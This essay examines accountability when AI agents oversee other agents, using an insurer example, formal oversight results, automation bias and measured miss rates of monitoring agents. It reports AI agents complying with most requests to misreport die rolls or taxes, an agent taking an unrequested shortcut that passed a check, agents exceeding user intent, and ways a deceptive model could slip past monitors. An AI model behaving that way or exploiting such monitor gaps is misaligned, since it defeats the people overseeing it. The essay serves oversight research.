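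The arrangement gives agent 1 every decision at a point that scores 1, agent 2 every decision at a point that scores 2, and so on up to $k$. A single move can lower the score by at most one, so every path to harm includes a drop from 2 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. Each agent can prevent the harm by never making a move that lowers the score.

The method runs in polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the size of the decision process rather than exponentially. This is an advantage, but the process itself can be very large. If every sequence of choices gets its own branch, six two-way choices lead to 64 endpoints and twenty lead to more than a million.

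The three-factory process starts at a score of 1, so no arrangement of it can ensure two-oversight. In this case, the method has one agent make every decision that matters. This makes the theorem hard to use against a single overseer, because if the only aim is to leave no gap, a single controller is enough whenever any arrangement is.

### What the test finds at the insurer

Suppose the only harm that counts is paying an invalid claim. The assessment agent can refuse the claim and the monitoring agent can block the approval, so either can prevent the payment on its own. The insurer therefore has two-oversight. Mohsen and Naumov say that two-oversight protects against one rogue agent, and it does if the other agent uses its power to stop the payment.

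Under the definition, an agent is responsible if it could have acted, whether or not it recognised that it should. A monitoring agent that can't recognise an invalid claim could still block it, so two agents that miss the same invalid claims count as two responsible agents.

The test reveals more if refusing a valid claim also counts as a harm. Suppose the assessment agent wrongly refuses one. It could not have guaranteed payment, because the monitoring agent might have blocked an approval. The monitoring agent could not have guaranteed payment either, because it sees only approvals. By the definition, nobody is responsible, just as on the four paths at the lakes. An insurer that looked only at its financial losses could easily miss this.

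The insurer could close the gap by letting the monitoring agent overturn refusals as well, giving it the final say on both payments and refusals. But the assessment agent could then no longer guarantee any outcome, and only the monitoring agent would be responsible for a wrong payment. The insurer would have traded two-oversight of payments for one-oversight of both payments and refusals. That may be a good trade, and the formal method lets the insurer see it before any policyholder loses money.

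The answer depends on how responsibility is defined. Under one definition that Mohsen and Naumov discuss, the responsible agent is whoever removed the last chance of avoiding harm. If factory 1 uses A and factory 2 uses C, that agent is factory 2. When agents act one after another, at most one of them can remove the last chance, so two-oversight would be impossible under this definition. Combining it with their own definition doesn't achieve a higher level of oversight than their theorem already gives.

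Responsibility is harder still to assign when agents vote simultaneously. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote whether to kill a cat, and all three vote to kill it. No agent's vote alone could have saved the cat or ensured its death, so neither definition makes anyone responsible. Most people would hold all three responsible, because each could have voted to spare the cat and didn't. A definition based on best effort would also make all three responsible, but Mohsen and Naumov can't apply it to decisions taken in sequence. An organisation that lets its agents settle claims by simultaneous majority vote should therefore not expect the *k*-oversight result to cover those decisions.

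Even where the result applies, being able to prevent a harm is different from having a duty to explain it or pay for it. If the fish die at the six factories, two AI agents are responsible under the definition. But a fisherman who has lost his living would bring his claim against the multinational that owns the factories, whether it used one agent or ten. A party that is vicariously responsible can also have the duty without having been able to prevent the harm. The multinational can use peer oversight to arrange its agents so that a second one can catch the first one's mistake, but this doesn't change the fisherman's claim.

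### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, think agents could also take on the duty to explain, at least in part. They want agents that can explain their conduct to others, demand explanations from other agents and act on what they learn. Drawing on research about public institutions, they divide the process into three phases, in which the party under scrutiny gives its account, the other party questions it, and a judgment follows. The judgment can lead to correcting the error, punishing whoever caused it, compensating the person harmed, or changing the system so that the error doesn't recur.

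They illustrate this with a fictional earthquake. A supply robot on its way to a damaged zone blocks a rescue robot on a narrow route. The supply robot gives way and takes another route, where it meets a hazard that isn't on its map. The supplies arrive hours late, and the condition of the wounded gets much worse.

A human operator asks for an explanation. The supply robot says that it gave way to the rescue robot, and the rescue robot confirms that it was on a high-priority mission. The operator then asks the supply robot why it didn't request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow this only for missions with a priority above 5 and only when the existing map is at least a day old. The mission qualified, but the map was two hours old.

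The operator lowers the limit to one hour for all the robots, sends a large drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so that they can fly more often. A few days later several of them stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the operator never asked a maintenance technician about the likely effects. A new rule requires operators to do so in future.

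The scenario makes a good case for agents that can explain themselves. The operator found the faulty rule by asking a few questions, and one correction reached every robot. At the insurer, an auditing agent could question the assessment agent about a refusal within minutes, ask what it would have decided if it had treated the pipe and the floor separately, and propose a new instruction for all 40 copies. The human auditor took months to find the same misreading. Much of the value of accountability comes from learning from mistakes in this way, and agents might do a lot of it among themselves.

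But a human is in charge of every exchange in the story. The operator questions the robots, and the supervisor questions the operator. The only remedies are a late delivery and some new rules, and nobody compensates the wounded. The robots can also cite the exact rule they followed, whereas a language model's explanation may not match how it reached its decision.

Cranefield and Oren describe Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft accountability, in which an institution must answer questions, and hard accountability, which also requires someone with the power to impose sanctions or compensation. Agents could plausibly provide the soft form to one another. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational agent to put more effort into tasks for which others can sanction it. That may be true of an agent built to maximise an explicit score that the sanction lowers, but language-model agents in ordinary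 use don't work that way.

The proposal is a research agenda that leaves practical questions open. An agent has to decide what to record before it knows what anyone will ask, and condense that record for a human who can't read all of it. The agent that asks for the account must decide whether asking is worth the effort. For example, if a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, nobody can fairly complain that 20 was possible. If the taxi arrives 31 minutes late and the passenger misses an expensive flight, an inquiry may be worthwhile. Cranefield and Oren also warn that each inquiry tends to add a rule for everyone, so agents could overload one another with procedures, as universities do to their staff.

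Businesses already share work among many people while holding one person accountable for it. In a RACI matrix, a common business tool that Cranefield and Oren mention, any number of people can be responsible for carrying out an activity, but only one is accountable for it. The insurer could likewise have its agents question one another and still name the claims manager as the accountable person.

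### Agents as legal persons

A more radical proposal would make the agent itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated robots the status of "electronic person", making them responsible for the damage they cause. The Parliament later moved away from the idea, stating in a 2020 resolution that AI systems have no legal personality.

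The best argument for the idea is an analogy with companies. A company has no mind or body, yet it can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. *Distributional AGI Safety* points to corporate law as a model for harm that many agents cause together. The law holds a company liable as one entity, so a victim doesn't have to work out which employee was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues think similar legal and technical structures could make a group of agents liable as a unit. The insurer's auditor would then not have to find one decisive step in a log.

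The comparison works only if the agent has enough money to cover the damages it owes. Suppose the vendor turns its monitoring agent into a legal person with $10,000 in the bank. The agent wrongly passes 20 payments of $4,200 each, and the insurer loses $84,000. The insurer wins its case but collects only $10,000, which leaves it $74,000 short. The vendor chose the model and set the thresholds, but this kind of personhood would limit its loss to the $10,000 it put in and leave the insurer to bear the rest.

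The law could require the agent to hold enough capital or insurance to cover its likely mistakes. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes both stakes and insurance without requiring personhood for either. Whoever provides the money will want to control how the agent behaves. The agent then looks very much like an ordinary company with investors, which the vendor could set up today. Companies respond to fines because shareholders lose money and the managers who make the decisions can lose their jobs. An agent with a bank account but no such people behind it could pay compensation until the money ran out, but nobody would have a reason to make further mistakes less likely.

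An AI agent doesn't have to be a legal person to have legal duties. A law could require agents to refuse to forge documents or conceal payments, and agents trained on that rule might follow it more reliably than some employees do. Their refusals would prevent harm that no later penalty could undo. But if an agent broke the rule, a court would have to order someone to repair it, withdraw it or pay the victim, and the only candidates would be the provider that built it and the deployer that put it to work.

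## The case that dividing supervision moves responsibility and can hide it

If only a provider or a deployer can answer for an AI agent, each has a reason to blame the other, and every supervisor added between them gives both something else to blame. Critics of divided supervision can accept that a second check may catch some errors, but they object that each new supervisor also makes it easier to shift blame, usually without adding anyone who could explain the outcome or pay for it.

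Suppose the insurer responds to the wrong $4,200 payment by buying a second monitoring agent and having a claims clerk sign every approval. The next time it pays an invalid claim, it can blame the new agent, the agent's vendor or the clerk. The agent can't be held accountable, the clerk can't repay much out of a salary, and the vendor will accept liability only for what its contract covers.

### The nearest human takes the blame

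In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term for a human who had little control over an automated system but bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails. The name comes from the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Here the human protects the technology, because people go on believing that the system worked and the operator failed. Elish says this can happen by accident or on purpose.

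One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally stopped the flow of secondary cooling water, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. Then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

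The operators did make the accident worse, and Elish doesn't deny it. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running, and the control room's designers had left the operators to guess. Headlines blamed "human error", which in practice meant the operators' errors, not the managers' or the designers'.

Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without the software that normally prevents a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up while another pushed it down, and neither could tell from the controls what the other was doing. When the plane tilted too steeply, the computer treated the sensor readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the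 nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover causes an accident, the software has still met its standard, so only the pilot could have failed. A contract for a monitoring agent could easily have the same effect. If the vendor promises only that the agent will show its verdict to a human before any payment, the agent has done its job once the clerk sees the verdict.

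Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had delivered no dose. There were six known accidents, and the blame reached the manufacturer. Elish points out that the technician could only have known something was wrong from patients who felt pain. The public also didn't hear about the accidents until about two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the software. Humans seem more likely to become crumple zones when the news comes out fast and they were visibly at the controls, as the clerk who signs an approval is.

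People outside the organisation can also take the blame. Elish writes that Google's self-driving cars were in a surprising number of rear-end collisions, which Google attributed to the drivers of the other cars. She suggests that the self-driving cars may have driven in ways those drivers didn't expect. The insurer could similarly accuse its claimant of giving a false date for a leak when her assistant had filled in an ambiguous field.

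### Three causes of an accountability vacuum

An article in *AI Matters* (2026), a publication of the Association for Computing Machinery, calls the result an accountability vacuum and attributes it to distributed causation, speed of execution and missing norms.

The Flight 447 case shows how hard it can be for courts to assign responsibility when a harm has several causes. In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026 an appeals court convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said the lower court had ignored "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus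 Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The courts disagreed about whether the pilots' mistakes broke the causal link between the companies' failures and the deaths or were part of it.

A similar disagreement could arise over a delegation chain. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that an orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context, so "neither bears clear responsibility". In a human organisation, the chain of command would determine who is responsible. The paper describes the difficulty fairly, but neither agent could have been held accountable in the first place. The auditor is worse off because she can no longer trace the decision up through people who each knew what they had approved.

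On speed, the most careful argument comes from Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*. They consider software teams in which agents write code, automated tests check it and a human approves it. An entity $E$ has *authority* over a decision $D$ if it holds the formal right to make it. It has *capacity* if, in the time available, it can work out what the decision rests on and how it could go wrong. A responsibility vacuum exists when the decision went ahead and nobody had both:

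$$\text{Vacuum}(D)\iff\text{Occurred}(D)\wedge\forall E:\neg\big(\text{Authority}(E,D)\wedge\text{Capacity}(E,D)\big)$$

Suppose the clerk needs eight minutes to understand a claim, so she can understand 60 in an eight-hour day. The insurer needs her to sign 600, which leaves 48 seconds for each. She has authority over all 600 but the capacity to understand at most a tenth of them. Romanchuk and Bondar call signing the rest without understanding them *ritual review*.

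They also argue that adding more automated checks makes this worse. If the second monitoring agent adds another green tick to each claim, the clerk can read both ticks in a few seconds, while reading the policy still takes minutes. Under pressure she'll read the ticks, and eventually she may stop opening the file. When something goes wrong, the clerk points to the ticks, which are based on what the agents reported, and nobody who approved the claim understood it.

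The argument is conceptual, and Romanchuk and Bondar offer no data for it. It leaves open whether the extra checks reduce errors. The insurer might well pay fewer invalid claims after adding the second agent, even if nobody understood the claims it paid. The vacuum concerns personal responsibility for individual decisions. The company still made the payment, and a policyholder whose valid claim it refused could still complain to it.

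Missing norms are harder to identify. Elish notes that the rules and customs for autonomous technology are still forming, and that early impressions of who was at fault can influence later law. She adds that people who blame themselves for an accident may not use their legal rights. Similarly, if the clerk refused to sign more than 60 approvals a day, she might have no professional standard to cite in her defence.

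*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu, 2026) claims to prove that legitimate ways of assigning accountability exist below a threshold of agent autonomy, and that above it "distributed accountability mechanisms become necessary". Tibebu tested the predictions on 3,000 synthetic groups of humans and agents and found no violations. This gives some support to the mathematics, but synthetic groups can't show that real organisations fit the theorem's assumptions. If they do, the result is awkward for everyone in this dispute, because insisting on one accountable party would fail where agents are most autonomous, and the alternative would be to divide accountability further.

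### A signature without a review

*AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion post on a European Commission website, makes the charge most bluntly. It describes a radiologist who signs off a thousand AI readings in a shift, which is about 29 seconds each over eight hours. The signature makes the radiologist legally liable and satisfies the regulator, but the radiologist hasn't done the thinking it is supposed to represent. The post calls this arrangement "human-as-shield".

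The post criticizes automated supervision on similar grounds. A monitoring product issues a clean report, the deploying company shows it to a regulator as proof of care, and the regulator's AI tools may confirm it. Everyone then has a paper trail, but nobody has checked whether the claim is true. The post compares this with credit ratings before 2008, when the companies being rated paid for their ratings.

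The post overstates its evidence. Its main example is the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, whose lawyers filed briefs that cited nonexistent cases. The post treats this as proof that no human review can catch an AI system's confident mistakes. One failure can't prove that, and the news doesn't cover reviewers who catch a fake citation before filing. The radiologist seems to be an illustration rather than a documented case.

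Romanchuk and Bondar note that an approval record looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined anything. An investigator who finds a clerk's name on a payment learns who signed it but can't tell whether the clerk had a real chance to refuse. Divided supervision can therefore hide responsibility as well as move it, because the records appear complete.

People may not shift blame to whoever limits an overseer's choices. *Don't blame me* (2026) tested the effect of a support system that narrowed the overseer's available actions and was sometimes wrong. In the experiment, 274 people watched over a simulated autonomous drone in ten critical situations, with six possible actions for each. Participants' judgments of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change between conditions. If investigators think the same way, a vendor could narrow a reviewer's options without attracting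 more blame.

### Following the blame for the $4,200

In the original case there is no clerk. The auditor starts with the claims manager because her name is on the limit. She says she relied on the monitoring agent. The vendor says its agent worked as specified and that the insurer should have tested it on its own exclusions. The insurer's technology department says the assessment agent had passed its tests, and all three answers may be true.

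We can check whether blame follows control by comparing what each party could have changed with what it could lose. The table includes the clerk the insurer adds afterwards.

| Party | What it could change | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment agent | How it read the exclusion | Nothing |
| Monitoring agent | Whether the approval went through | Nothing |
| Vendor | The monitoring agent's base model and default rules | Whatever the contract provides, and perhaps the customer |
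| Claims manager | The limit, and whether anyone sampled paid claims | Her standing and possibly her job |
| Clerk, added later | Any single payment, given time to read the claim | Her job |
| Insurer | The whole arrangement | The $4,200 |

When the insurer brought in the monitoring agent, the vendor gained considerable control over which claims get paid but, without a suitable contract, little exposure. By contrast, the clerk has all the exposure of an approver but time to use her power on only a tenth of the claims, which closely fits Elish's description.

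The claims manager's case is less clear. Blaming her for misreading the exclusion would make her a crumple zone, but asking her why nobody sampled the payments would not. So the critics are right that adding supervisors made blame harder to trace, but wrong that everyone in the chain is merely a scapegoat.

### Delegation and dishonesty

The argument so far assumes that people lose track of responsibility, but they may also be glad to be rid of it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the basic task, participants reported ten die rolls they saw on a screen and earned one cent per point. Honest reports paid 35 cents and reporting all sixes paid 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by lying.

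The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the others instructed a simple program to report for them by writing a rule for each roll, choosing example data to train the program on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they wrote rules, about 50% when they chose training data, and about 15% when they set the dial. In a second study, with 801 participants, people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their results were almost the same.

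Köbis and colleagues favour the explanation that people like to profit from a lie without having to tell it. Someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine, while someone who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows they are asking for a lie. But vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, because honesty also fell by about 20 points when people had to write out every rule, a result the researchers hadn't expected.

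They then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for human and AI agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for AI. Human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll task and a similar task about declaring income for tax, even though refusing cost them money. AI agents carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task.

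Warnings helped, though general ones did little for most models. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. In a multi-agent system, the ban would reach the sub-agents only if the orchestrator passed it on or ordinary software inserted it.

None of the experiments involved agents that supervised or instructed other agents. Köbis and colleagues say that teams of humans and machines, and collusion within them, remain to be studied. The stakes were small, and nobody later asked the participants to explain themselves. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all well behind current models, so the compliance rates may be out of date. The findings about the people giving instructions should stay valid longer, because they don't depend on the model.

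Those findings suggest that a manager at the insurer who would never tell an employee to refuse valid claims might tell an orchestrator to cut payouts by 5% this quarter. The orchestrator turns this into instructions for the assessment agent, which starts reading exclusions broadly. Nobody ordered a wrongful refusal, and the manager can sincerely say so. An employee in the chain might have objected. If two employees in a row each complied with an improper order 40% of the time, it would get through 16% of the time, compared with about 90% for two agents that each complied 95% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since one refusal may well make another more likely, and a good monitoring agent might stop the order. However, Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, and in this case the log would contain the 5% target.

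Even before AI, people used intermediaries to avoid responsibility for selfish or dishonest choices. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and colleagues on sharing money. People who could choose a human agent to decide for them tended to choose the ones who gave away least. Köbis and colleagues found that people also preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. An insurer choosing between two monitoring agents based on their past results could be tempted in the same way.

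But delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The paper that describes Hamman's experiment found that people behaved more prosocially when they delegated to artificial agents in a group dilemma. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people treated others about equally well whether those others had chosen to hand a decision to a language model or the model had taken over at random. The harm in Köbis's experiments probably depends on people having something to gain from lying and being able to hide the lie behind a vague instruction.

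### When moving responsibility helps

Defenders of divided supervision can reply that moving responsibility isn't bad in itself. Moving the blame for the Flight 447 crash from the pilots to the companies was an improvement, because the companies had years to act and the pilots had under five minutes. Prosecutors argued that Airbus had underestimated the sensor problem and failed to inform airlines properly, and that Air France had failed to train its crews, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026).

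The same reasoning applies to the insurer. The clerk can read only a tenth of the claims properly, so even if she catches every error in them, she prevents about one wrong payment in ten. A vendor that replaced the shared base model could probably prevent far more, because its agent checks every approval. Making the vendor bear the loss instead of her would give the job of prevention to the party that can do it.

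*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) similarly proposes placing responsibility entirely on the humans who configure an agent, with strict liability so that a firm can't escape blame by citing the agent's autonomy. Investigators would rely on records that the infrastructure captures at the time, instead of the agent's own explanation. The proposal needs to define carefully who counts as configuring an agent. The claims manager configured the limit, and a rule that stopped at her would create another crumple zone. The rule should reach the companies that decided how the system would work.

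Romanchuk and Bondar also allow that moving responsibility can be useful. An organisation can slow its agents to the speed of its reviewers, make someone responsible for the results of a whole batch or system, or accept the agents' behaviour as its own liability. The second option suits the insurer. The claims manager can't understand 600 claims a day, but she could answer for a week's error rate if she had the authority to change the limit and the vendor.

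The critics' best answer is that such moves often come late or not at all. The conviction over Flight 447 came 17 years after the crash. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and together the fines come to about €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies plan to appeal, so the conviction isn't final.

### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement depends on whether overseers catch errors. If the monitoring agents and the clerk catch most invalid claims, critics have to explain why making responsibility somewhat less clear matters more than the harm prevented. But if the overseers mostly approve what they are shown, the insurer gains little from them beyond a name on the record.

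Defenders and critics also disagree about whether, once several companies have divided the work, the law still leaves someone who can pay compensation and explain what happened. Defenders expect contracts and liability rules to hold a solvent company with usable records responsible. Critics expect each company to disclaim responsibility for its share, so that none of them owes the policyholder anything even though several were involved.

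Even under good rules, the party named as responsible may not answer for failures in practice. A company can accept responsibility in its terms of service and then refuse to release its logs, or blame the clerk before anyone has investigated. The only way to learn whether companies do this is to study real incidents and see who gave an explanation, who paid and how long it took.

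## Whether human reviewers and monitoring agents catch what they are assigned to catch

Researchers and AI companies have begun to measure how many errors the overseers of AI agents catch. Most of the figures come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that such work accounts for nearly half of agents' actions on the company's public interface. A claims clerk's job differs from a programmer's, so detection rates from software are only a rough guide to the insurance case.

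### A laboratory that checks its agents' work

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where biologists and computer scientists give coding agents ordinary research tasks and ask whether a scientist would accept the way the agents did them. Passi and Singh use these cases to examine three ways of overseeing an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it during the run, and steering it beforehand.

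A task about fruit flies shows how an audit can miss an agent's error if it checks only the result. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. An auditor at the insurer could miss a similar error if she checked only whether each claim deserved payment. She would count a valid claim as a success even if the assessment agent had approved it for a bad reason, and the same reasoning might fail on the next claim.

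Going through agents' steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents had to answer one trivia question about which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. An auditor reading 240 words a minute would need half an hour to read them.

Passi and Singh describe an agent that labels each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg is on the ground or swinging. The lead researcher checks a simple plot of the left and right legs, which should alternate. But one programming language the agent uses counts from zero and another counts from one, so moving data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the plot still looks right. The laboratory doesn't watch its agents continuously, so this is better evidence of what a quick check can miss than of how well live monitoring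 works.

Steering the agent raised a different problem. With a short prompt, the agent had to guess at the method. A long prompt specified so much of the method that the scientists wondered what the agent had contributed. The insurer could have prevented the $4,200 payment by instructing the assessment agent to apply the exclusion to the floor as well as the pipe, but only if someone had foreseen the misreading.

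The fieldwork produced no error rates, and these scientists, unlike most people who use agents, were looking for mistakes. Passi and Singh argue that an overseer can intervene usefully only if she understands the system, can see what it is doing and can control it. The products they observed mostly offered ways to intervene, such as a pause button, and did much less to help users decide when to intervene. They also warn that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people stop expecting errors.

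### Reviewers who approve nearly everything

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a system that is usually right and stop checking it, even when the error would be easy to find. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the system had missed. Error rates reached about 55% in situations where the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

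Repetition causes a related problem, approval fatigue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's early post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had also written standing rules so that the agent would stop asking. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its staff let its coding agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python".

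Human reviewers can have a high approval rate and still be paying attention, since most requests are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI reviewer agent that approves 99.1% of the requests it receives, yet caught about 90% of the dangerous actions in one set of tests. To find out whether a reviewer is checking requests, someone has to show them one they should refuse.

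Anthropic studied whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a clearly dangerous command. Each worked on a coding task in a test environment, and partway through, the researchers replaced one permission request with the dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

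These results are bad for human approval, but there are reasons for caution. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces human approval, and it benefits when customers let agents run for longer. The testers had no project of their own at risk, and a programmer guarding her company's database might look harder, although she would also be busier. The study also measured how people typically click through approvals, not how well they review when they are careful. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense only if careful reviewers do much better than these testers did.

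People seem to engage more when the decision is bigger. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they still show that users were reading the plans.

Experienced users also supervise differently. In Anthropic's February data, newer users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching actively and stepping in when needed. That may be partly true, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much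 (17%). Someone who interrupts often for these reasons may get better code but still miss a dangerous command.

Loss of skill is harder to document. The World Economic Forum article argues that reviewers keep their judgment through practice, and that AI takes the practice away. Its example is a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts, may become worse at noticing what a contract has left out. This is plausible, but the article gives no measurements of how much skill people lose or how quickly. An insurer could measure this by giving its clerks a few claims every month without the agents' verdicts and tracking how many they get right. The article similarly suggests that people should regularly practise without the system, as pilots do without the autopilot.

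### Eight reviewers or forty

Even alert reviewers can only do so much in a day. Suppose the insurer's monitoring agents flag 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each:

$$2{,}000\times 2\text{ minutes}=4{,}000\text{ minutes}\approx 66.7\text{ hours}$$

That is 8.3 reviewers working eight hours each without a break. If meetings and rest leave each person six hours for reviewing, the insurer needs 12 people.

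These numbers are right only if the last review of the day is as good as the first. Each reviewer handles 240 items in an eight-hour day, but Anthropic's testers had become much worse after 50. To limit each reviewer to 50 items a day, the insurer would need 40 reviewers. The testers probably spent seconds on each request, so people who spend two minutes might review more items before getting worse. But an insurer that budgets for eight reviewers is relying on this and should check it.

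Autonomous coding systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), which proposes automated code review in response.

### How often monitoring agents miss

Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer a monitoring agent that reviews actions the user would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Like Apollo's Watcher, it runs a fast filter first, then a slower check on whatever the filter flags. OpenAI's Auto-review uses a separate agent to examine any request to act outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex normally works.

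| Monitor and test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter alone | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17% of 52 real cases | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, both stages, invented data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | – |
| Auto mode, the commands shown to the testers | 11% of 1,053 | – |
| Auto mode, Apollo Research's attacks, after improvements | 7% | – |
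| Auto-review, invented cases of an agent overstepping | 9.7% | – |

The 17% figure comes from real sessions in which the agent did more than its user wanted. These sessions are the most realistic test in the table but also the smallest. With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The later tests suggest some improvement, but they used different and mostly artificial actions.

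Adding the second stage reduces false alarms but lets slightly more harmful steps through. Suppose 12 of the insurer's 12,000 daily steps are harmful, and Anthropic's rates apply. The fast filter alone would catch about 11 of them, but it would also stop about 1,020 harmless steps, which would take reviewers 34 hours to clear at two minutes each. Both stages together would catch about 10 and stop 48 harmless steps, which would take 96 minutes to clear. The insurer would let roughly one more harmful step through each day but save the work of four people, which seems a good trade unless the extra step is a disaster.

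In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up" and mean something much smaller than what the agent then does. The monitor is therefore weakest at deciding whether the principal authorised the action, which is also what an investigator most needs to know afterwards.

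Delegation makes this harder because a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instructions where a user's request would normally be, so everything it does may look authorised. Anthropic has a monitor check the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while the monitor can still compare it with the user's request, and review the sub-agent's actions again before its results go back. At the insurer, the monitor would compare the orchestrator's instructions with the claims manager's, as well as the sub-agents' work with the orchestrator's instructions.

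All these rates cover only the actions that reach the monitor. In OpenAI's illustration of its own use, Codex takes 10,000 actions, and 9,280 stay inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check. Auto-review checks the other 720, approves 713 and denies 7. After those denials, Codex finds a safer route in four cases and stops to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could act within the sandbox or make a request that looks innocent, so Auto-review doesn't protect against deliberate deception. The insurer's monitoring agent has a similar gap, since it sees approvals but not refusals.

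Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and those who approve manually may do so because their work is riskier.

In a third test, the monitor had almost nothing to catch because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack its agents with hidden instructions, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%. Willison (2026) would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem for Claude Code users, but wants more independent confirmation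 first.

### Two monitors with the same blind spot

A second monitoring agent can catch harmful actions that the first misses. As with the assessment agent and its monitor, how much it helps depends on how often it fails on those same cases. If each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions and they fail independently, 1% get past both. But if the second misses 60% of what the first misses, 6% get past both. If the assessment agent wrongly approves six claims a day, an insurer with one monitor would pay about 60 of them over 100 days. Adding an independent second monitor would reduce that to about 6, but adding the correlated one would reduce it only to about 36.

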